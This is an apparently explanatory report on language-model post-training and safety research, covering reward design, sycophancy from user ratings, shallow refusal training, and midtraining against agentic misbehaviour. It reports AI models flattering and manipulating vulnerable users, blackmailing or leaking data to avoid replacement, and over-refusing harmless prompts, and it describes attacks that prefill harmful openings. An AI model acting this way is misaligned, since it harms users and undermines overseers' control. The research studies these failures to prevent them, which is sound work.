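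Correctness is also a poor measure of honesty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer and earns 1 point for being right and 0 for anything else. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting that it doesn't know earns nothing, so training favours a confident guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.6 and admitting ignorance would score higher. Someone has to choose the size of that penalty, since it can't be worked out from the answer key.

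An answer key also can't show whether the model should have answered. Accurate instructions for making a poison would earn full marks on a chemistry test. A developer could reward refusals on a list of dangerous requests, but a person or another model would have to decide which requests belong on it. A large gain from verifiable rewards is therefore evidence that a model can solve problems, but very little evidence of how it behaves when a user wants help with something harmful.

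### Turning criteria into a reward

Most useful answers have no single correct version, but people can often list what a good one should contain. A rubric is such a list, usually written for one prompt or one type of prompt by people or by a language model. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a simple way to turn its verdicts into a reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

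If a user describes chest pain, a rubric might give an answer 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 3 for listing other warning signs and 2 for using plain language. An answer that missed only the warning signs would earn 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. Reinforcement learning then uses this score as it would a reward model's. Unlike a reward model, a rubric lets the developer see why an answer scored badly and change the criterion responsible without collecting new comparisons.

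In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall score. HealthBench also uses an AI judge to mark answers against criteria that doctors wrote, so the test resembles the training, and patients or doctors might see a smaller difference. There is also a little human evidence. In the 2026 experiment with prompt-level reward specifications, which tailor the reward to each prompt, annotators favoured the trained model far more often than the original.

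Rubrics break a hard judgment into easier ones, but the reward then leaves out whatever the developer overlooked. If no criterion mentions invented references, the reward doesn't penalize them. Badly chosen criteria also do damage. A model trained on the grading scale from LIMA's experiments, for example, would have been rewarded for using lists everywhere.

Adding up points can also let minor virtues offset a serious fault. In the chest-pain example, an answer that never mentions an ambulance can still earn 0.5. The developer can prevent this by giving such answers a reward of zero, but only after recognising that the ambulance advice is essential. Essential criteria are easier to recognise in a familiar emergency than in a new kind of request.

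### Ratings from users

Users of a popular assistant constantly give free feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or reacting with a heart. Their ratings cover real requests instead of ones written for training. But users have no labelling instructions, and they may be rating how an answer made them feel.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

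OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals favour answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow OpenAI's written specification for model behaviour, and that users like. An April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

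This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose that signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Training favours the frank answer if the ratings have less than half the weight of the main signal, and the flattering answer if they have more than half.

OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

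The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI tried the model on a few users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it, as would be expected with an assistant trained to please users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had responded well. Paid raters also reward some flattery, so going back to them would reduce this problem but not remove it.

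Ratings can also mislead because they depend on when in a conversation a message comes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. The chatbot began to say "bye" more often, in one example at every turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to send a "love" reaction at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the reward model learned to treat a sign that the conversation was ending as a sign of a good answer.

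The most serious evidence comes from Williams and Carroll (2024), who trained language models on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Some of these users would reward manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

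Real users may be harder to identify or manipulate than simulated ones. But if a deployed model did learn to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, its average rating would still look good and most of its conversations would be fine. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a reviewer who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones.

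## Is safety training confined to the first words of an answer?

In the models that researchers have examined token by token, safety training changes the opening words of a reply to a harmful request far more than later words. This helps explain why a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, and why later fine-tuning can weaken its refusals. Several remedies protect the opening words or extend the training further into the answer, and they need little new human feedback. But most of the evidence comes from small open models released in 2023 and 2024, and it concerns refusals, which are only one part of behaving safely.

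### How far into an answer the training reaches

Lin and colleagues found that post-training in general changes the early tokens of an answer most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in safety training. It defines "shallow safety alignment" as training that changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

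Researchers paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model predict these answers one token at a time, then calculated the KL divergence between their predictions at every position. They did the same with Google's Gemma 7B. For both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

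A model can become very unlikely to give a harmful answer without changing beyond the first token, because

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

If training cuts the probability of an answer's first token from 50% to 0.1%, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probability of the remaining tokens given the first stays the same.

Qi and colleagues then tested how much of a model's safety could come from a few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which rarely refuses, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When the team started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained versions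 of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without the added opening, so it made the base models look about as safe as the trained ones. Starting with only "I apologize" left both base models at about 14%, probably because an apology doesn't always lead to a refusal.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of safety training is also concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary. It identified the 50 tokens whose probability differed most between Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version on harmful questions, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely throughout the base model's answers cut its rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%. This is evidence about where refusals come from, but the method isn't a usable safeguard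 because making "cannot" more likely at every step would probably spoil ordinary answers too.

### Why tests and human labels miss it

A standard safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts the harmful replies. A model can pass whether training changed only the first five tokens of its answers or taught it to stop itself at any point. Even the base models score well when given a borrowed opening. But a shallowly trained model is much less safe whenever its answer opens differently.

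Ordinary training data have the same gap. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Qi and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, an assistant that nearly always opens with a refusal produces hardly any bad openings for the reward model to penalise. If developers bought more comparisons of such responses, labellers would mostly be comparing refusals.

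Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Fine-tuning raises a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.99 if the base model gives "I" a 1% chance of opening the reply, but only 0.05 if it gives "request" a 95% chance of following "I cannot fulfill your". Because the base model already predicts how refusals continue, most of the learning happens where they begin.

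Their proof assumes that the later tokens are nearly certain. In their measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, the average token probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 50%, where the push is still half its maximum. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow training, but the measurements support a weaker effect than the proof describes.

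### A few hundred examples, and what they cost

If a model mainly has to learn how to begin a refusal, it shouldn't need many examples. LIMA's 13 safety examples were too few to make it reliable, but nobody had varied the number. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did so systematically in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuning LLaMA and Falcon base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. They needed no new comparisons. The harmful requests came from questions that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written to provoke a model, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, which the researchers reviewed.

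Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training set) were enough to reduce them substantially. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

Safety training carried over imperfectly from questions to instructions. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions, such as "Is drinking cool?", and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions, such as "List reasons why drinking is cool." Models that had learned to refuse questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on instructions. A mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. The number of examples therefore matters less than whether they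 cover the forms that requests will take, which people have to anticipate.

More safety examples also made the models refuse harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" It had evidently learned to react partly to words like "shoot" and "kill", whatever the user wanted.

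Later models still refuse some safe prompts. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on two benchmarks but also causes false refusals. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that sound dangerous but that human annotators judged safe to answer. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek's R1 complied with 87.5%. Model size did not reliably predict compliance. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 78.4% of the prompts, and the one with 405 billion complied with 56.3%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused.

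### Losing refusals to harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a particular job. The assistant may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even if none of the new examples is harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on three ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced harmful answers after fine-tuning. The last column shows the results when the team limited changes to the first five tokens of each answer.

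| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summarising dialogues | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, writing database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, summarising dialogues | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, writing database queries | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
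| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, school mathematics | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Llama became much less safe after two of the tasks, while Gemma hardly changed. Newer results are also mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. But when Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic, its rate of harmful answers fell from 1.6% to 1.3% on one test and from 3.0% to 2.5% on another, and rose from 7.0% to 8.0% on a third. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found comparatively modest safety losses from ordinary data in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and argue that the risk depends on how the training changes behaviour as well as on whether its content is harmful. Developers can't assume that harmless data will either preserve or destroy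 refusals, so they have to test the model again after fine-tuning.

One explanation is that safety training is shallow, so the model's refusals depend on how its response begins. Summaries and database queries begin with the answer itself, so fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to start answering straight away. The last column of the table supports this, since restraining the first five tokens during fine-tuning prevented most of Llama's loss of safety.

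Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, look instead to the amount of data behind each stage of training. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data together, and argue that further training disturbs what it learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. In their theory, the product

(size of a dataset) × (change in the model's divergence from that dataset)

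is the same for every dataset after a given disturbance. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little more fine-tuning moves the model 10,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one does most of the stretching. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

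One of two tests of this idea used copies of Llama models saved at three points during fine-tuning, and trained each copy on another's answers. Moving a later copy back towards an earlier one gave a lower training loss than moving forwards in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). An earlier copy's answers might also have been easier to learn, because training loss depends partly on how predictable the answers are.

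In the other test, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out better but deteriorated faster. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of a small Llama-style model that had more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to a stronger pull back toward the pretrained state when safety training has moved a model further from it.

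This result casts doubt on the idea that collecting more of the same data makes refusals durable. It also conflicts with what the spring formula seems to imply, which is that the effects of a larger safety dataset should be harder to disturb. The second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data produce the same rebound. Elasticity may partly explain why refusals fade, but the evidence that the opening tokens matter is more direct, because protecting them made refusals fade less.

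### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

To protect the opening, Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual training push on each token by

2 × σ(β × log[p_original / p_now])

where p_original is the probability the safety-trained model gave the token, p_now is its current probability, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1, so training proceeds as normal. As the token becomes more likely than before, the multiplier shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the multiplier is about 0.02 with a β of 2 and 0.89 with a β of 0.1. The model can therefore learn the new task freely except in its opening words.

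Scores were usually only slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama lost less than two points on summaries and database queries, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma's scores barely changed.

PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protects particular words wherever they occur. During fine-tuning, it keeps the model's relative probabilities for 50 safety-related tokens close to those of the original assistant, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested it under harsher conditions, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. After ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to about 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. The rate was between 13.5% and 29.5% with PACT and between 45.5% and 80% with Qi and colleagues' method, compared with 7% before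 fine-tuning. PACT lowered accuracy on the tasks by 0.8 to 3.1 points.

The 50 tokens account for less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. In one set of experiments, a version that constrained the whole vocabulary had a HarmBench rate of 73%. Limiting the constraint to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from also using the original assistant's predictions with the user's prompt removed, so that harmful prompts in the training data could not distort them.

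PACT helped much less when all the data were harmless. In the news-sorting experiment, where ordinary fine-tuning had done almost no damage, PACT lowered the HarmBench rate from 8% to 6% but also reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. Neither method needs new human labels, but both can only preserve refusals a model already has.

### Training beyond the opening

Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the safety training itself beyond the first words of an answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then switches to a refusal. The switch came at a random point within the first 100 tokens, except in half the training cases, where the reply refused from the start. They mixed these with ordinary instructions and the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour.

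In tests where a reply already had a harmful opening, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 42% to 57% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for the retrained model. Retraining also reduced the success rates of two other kinds of attack on the model's refusals, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also kept more of its safety when the team later fine-tuned it on harmless data.

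Such recoveries are incoherent as prose, and no labeller would naturally write one. Even a much larger collection of ordinary human demonstrations would therefore probably have lacked examples like these 256. The researchers had to add them to a finished assistant because Meta had not released its full training procedure. So the experiment doesn't show how many recoveries a base model would need.

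The way developers present preference data can also affect how far safety training reaches into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

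*FalseReject* aims to train models to consider what a request means before deciding how to respond. Each training example pairs an alarming but harmless question with a reply that sets out the safe and unsafe readings, answers the safe one in detail and warns about the unsafe one. AI models wrote both the questions and the replies. The researchers fine-tuned base models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses from Llama-3 8B. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests, while the other two tests contain harmless requests that look harmful.

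| Training data | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench | FalseReject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 94.7 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary instructions plus 1,300 examples | 95.6 | 64.7 | 98.8 |
| General reasoning examples | 32.9 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| General reasoning examples plus 1,300 examples | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In the third row, a base model trained only on general reasoning examples mishandled two-thirds of the harmful requests. Adding 1,300 examples corrected this without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Datasets like those behind s1 and LIMO may cause the same problem, but neither paper tested refusals.

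However, the scoring favors this method because it accepts any reply that engages with a request but leaves out anything dangerous, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. A model that replied this way to every prompt would score 100% on all three tests, and the training examples teach models to reply this way. The scores don't measure how often a user with an innocent question got a full answer. The gain for the model trained on ordinary instructions was also much smaller on OR-Bench, which other researchers built, than on *FalseReject*'s own test.

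The examples did seem to affect more of the answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated the token-by-token comparison and found that, after the first few tokens, their models differed more from the base models than the official assistants did. Some of that difference could come from the unusual format of the replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a related result for a model that assesses a request before deciding what to do. The effect of training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first words.

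### Which models have researchers tested?

The original token-by-token measurements cover Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. *FalseReject* extended them to the official versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. Its survey of refusals also covers stronger commercial models, up to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025, but measures only their answers. PACT's four models are also from 2024. The newest model in the fine-tuning studies is Qwen3-4B, from 2025, which was used in *Safety Offset Learning*.

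Outsiders can't easily repeat this comparison on today's leading commercial systems, because it requires the probabilities of both the assistant and its base model, and the companies don't release their base models. Many current systems also reason at length before they answer, so the decision to refuse may no longer occur in their first visible words. Shallow safety training may persist in the best models of 2026 or may have largely disappeared. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

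### When nobody has asked for harm

All these experiments measure responses to harmful requests, or to harmless requests that resemble them. An assistant could handle both perfectly and still state a guess as fact or encourage a reckless plan. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people who had asked for nothing harmful, which a test of refusals would not have detected. A standard opening like "I cannot" would not have fixed those answers, because the right reply depended on what each user had said.

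Bianchi and colleagues found a related gap between how a model answers questions about its opinions and how it responds to instructions. Even the LLaMA model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim.

They also gave their models instructions based on dangerous misconceptions, such as explaining why drivers should put a potato in the exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. A person who sends this request may well believe the claim and mean no harm. The researchers counted how often a reply began with "No" or "I am sorry". By that count, a bare apology does as well as an explanation of the danger, although only the explanation would stop the person from trying it.

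## Which small datasets carry good behaviour into new situations?

A few thousand well-made examples can change how a model behaves in situations very different from the examples, and developers can produce them without collecting new human comparisons. In 2026, Anthropic reported such results from training models on reasons for good conduct and on documents about it, and OpenAI reported them from rewarding traits such as honesty in realistic conversations. But the effects can be fragile. In one independent test, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples reversed a model's choices, though in conversation it still endorsed the original principles.

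### What the chat data had not covered

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The agent handles email for a fictional organisation. In one scenario, its goal is to serve American interests, and it reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests. Nobody in the scenario asks for anything harmful, so a habit of refusing harmful requests does not protect against this behaviour.

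Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem too, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company dealt with it. The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which came from chat-based RLHF and involved no tools. That data had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation.

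The team thinks that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character named Claude. If this explanation is right, more human comparisons of ordinary chats would have helped little.

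### The right action, and the reasons for it

The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate was 22%. To lower it, they had Claude generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the opportunity. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though the situations were much like the tests.

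They then improved the responses without changing what the assistant did. While generating each response, they gave the model an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. In one, the assistant observed that changing performance data would falsify records, called the measure being used inadequate, and planned to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the team trimmed every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

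Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's RLHF preference model (a reward model) to choose transcripts. This worked even less well than only checking that the assistant had behaved. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging proper conduct in this setting. Human feedback on one kind of situation may therefore be a bad guide to another, even when a reward model can apply it to unlimited new examples.

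### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Good scores after training on near-copies of a test are weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The team therefore looked for training data that did not resemble the tests. The best set they found consists of conversations in which the assistant only gives advice, and the user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid needs human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks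 why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests speeding up approvals and automating only the measures that are easy to reverse.

Just 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as a set of synthetic scenarios 28 times larger, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the data in six steps:

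1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, a long document on how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and rewrite it.
5. Write a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

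Leaving out step 4 raised the misbehaviour rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Evidently, neither the questions nor reasonable first-draft answers had much effect on their own. The last step resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI, but uses a detailed passage instead of a one-line principle.

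Kutasov and colleagues believe the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since rewriting may also have made the answers longer, clearer or more detailed.

The advice data had a very different form from the tests, but the team chose its subject and selected the dataset with those tests in mind. When generating the data, they gave the model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also tried many datasets and picked this one as the best after comparing them on the same three scenarios.

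### Training on documents and stories

Developers can also teach a base model about the behaviour they want before they fine-tune it. This is a form of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model learns to predict the text of documents. Claude wrote the documents for Anthropic's experiments. Some discuss the constitution in the style of ordinary web text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and others are stories about AIs that behave well.

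Training on a large set of these documents and stories, then fine-tuning on general chats, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not involve blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, with narration explaining how a character stayed calm or set a boundary. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

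The full collection had over 300 million tokens, about 100 times as many as the advice set, so it was small only in the human effort it required. Results kept improving as the team added documents. The same material rewritten as questions and answers taught the constitution's contents less effectively, perhaps because models usually learn facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how to respond.

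The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller, Haiku-class model, but that training targeted harmlessness and so encouraged the same behaviour. The documents also did not fully change how the models described themselves. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about its values depending on whether it was asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

### What a preference for cream cheese can teach

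Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine which motive a model learns. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different documents. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things, while the second copy's documents explained them as a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on chats that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy tended to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second was more likely to take pro-American positions on politics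 and culture. Models trained only on the documents showed these wider preferences less strongly.

The team then applied the method to scenarios like the blackmail tests, in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations that followed a spec and used no tools. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent misbehaved. In the last two rows, the examples include written-out reasoning, as in an OpenAI method called deliberative alignment.

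| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. After midtraining on 41 million tokens, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to match the results of fine-tuning alone. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times less when they did. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehaviour with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show whether the documents helped.

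As with Anthropic's advice data, the team had the failure in mind when they wrote the spec, which specifically addresses self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and borrows Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The experiment shows that lessons from documents and conversations can carry over to an agent with tools, but it doesn't show that they carry over to a moral problem the team hadn't considered.

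Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. They started with five rules, then added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed subrules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

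### When 164 examples point the other way

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training is less helpful. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that sets qualifications for each voyage and gives priority to crews with fewer voyages that year. The other set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

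The team trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens from one of the two document sets. They then fine-tuned every copy on 8,192 assignments in which both rules lead to the same crew. As in the cheese experiment, each copy usually followed the rule in its documents when the two rules later led to different crews. The copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

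The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases where the rules conflict and the clerk picks the cheapest crew. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. A similar change in the other direction cut the profit-trained model's rate from 92% to 46%.

In conversation, the altered charter model recalled the clauses about as well as the unaltered one and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. A developer who tested the model by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

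The other 8,028 examples fit either rule, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that favoured one over the other. This makes the result less strange, but it is still just as worrying. A developer's examples may not show how a model should behave in many situations, and a few careless labels could teach it the wrong behaviour in one of them. Human preference data could easily contain that many bad labels, since raters sometimes choose a flattering answer over a correct one.

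Baines and colleagues also tested two of the charter's seven clauses that the documents covered but the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The examples all followed the charter. GLM-4.5-Air applied these two clauses correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. Both models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses, even without the documents.

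Results were worse for a fictional programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning on code that used four of its unusual rules made models less likely to use four others they knew only from documents. In the largest model, use of those other rules fell from about 75% to 50% after training on 1,024 examples. The models may have learned to leave these rules out because the examples never used them.

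### A partial replication

The same researchers repeated Li and colleagues' experiments as closely as the published materials allowed and reproduced the main result. Their own training runs ended with 6% misbehaviour for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original 5% and 7%.

The cheese result was less consistent. Documents about affordability might make a model favour cheap things whether or not it sees any cheese chats, so Baines and colleagues calculated how much the combination adds:

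extra effect = T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is the strength of the wider preference. If documents alone raise it by 10 points, chats alone by 5 and both together by 25, the extra effect of combining them is 10 points. Tests of both preferences in six models gave 12 results, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the family used in the original experiment, the effect was clear for pro-American views but absent for affordability.

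They also replaced some of the good examples in the agent experiment with ones that violated the spec. Replacing 2% raised Qwen2.5's misbehaviour from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had never seen the documents. Replacing 20% raised it to 67%, as high as before any of this training, though models fine-tuned on the same examples without the documents did even worse. Qwen3's misbehaviour returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

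Documents gave real protection here, far more than in the trading world. This could be partly because pretraining attaches moral associations to blackmail and leaking secrets, but few to a charter for assigning crews. Baines and colleagues used public methods, ran most conditions only once, and acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods.

### When later training ignores the lesson

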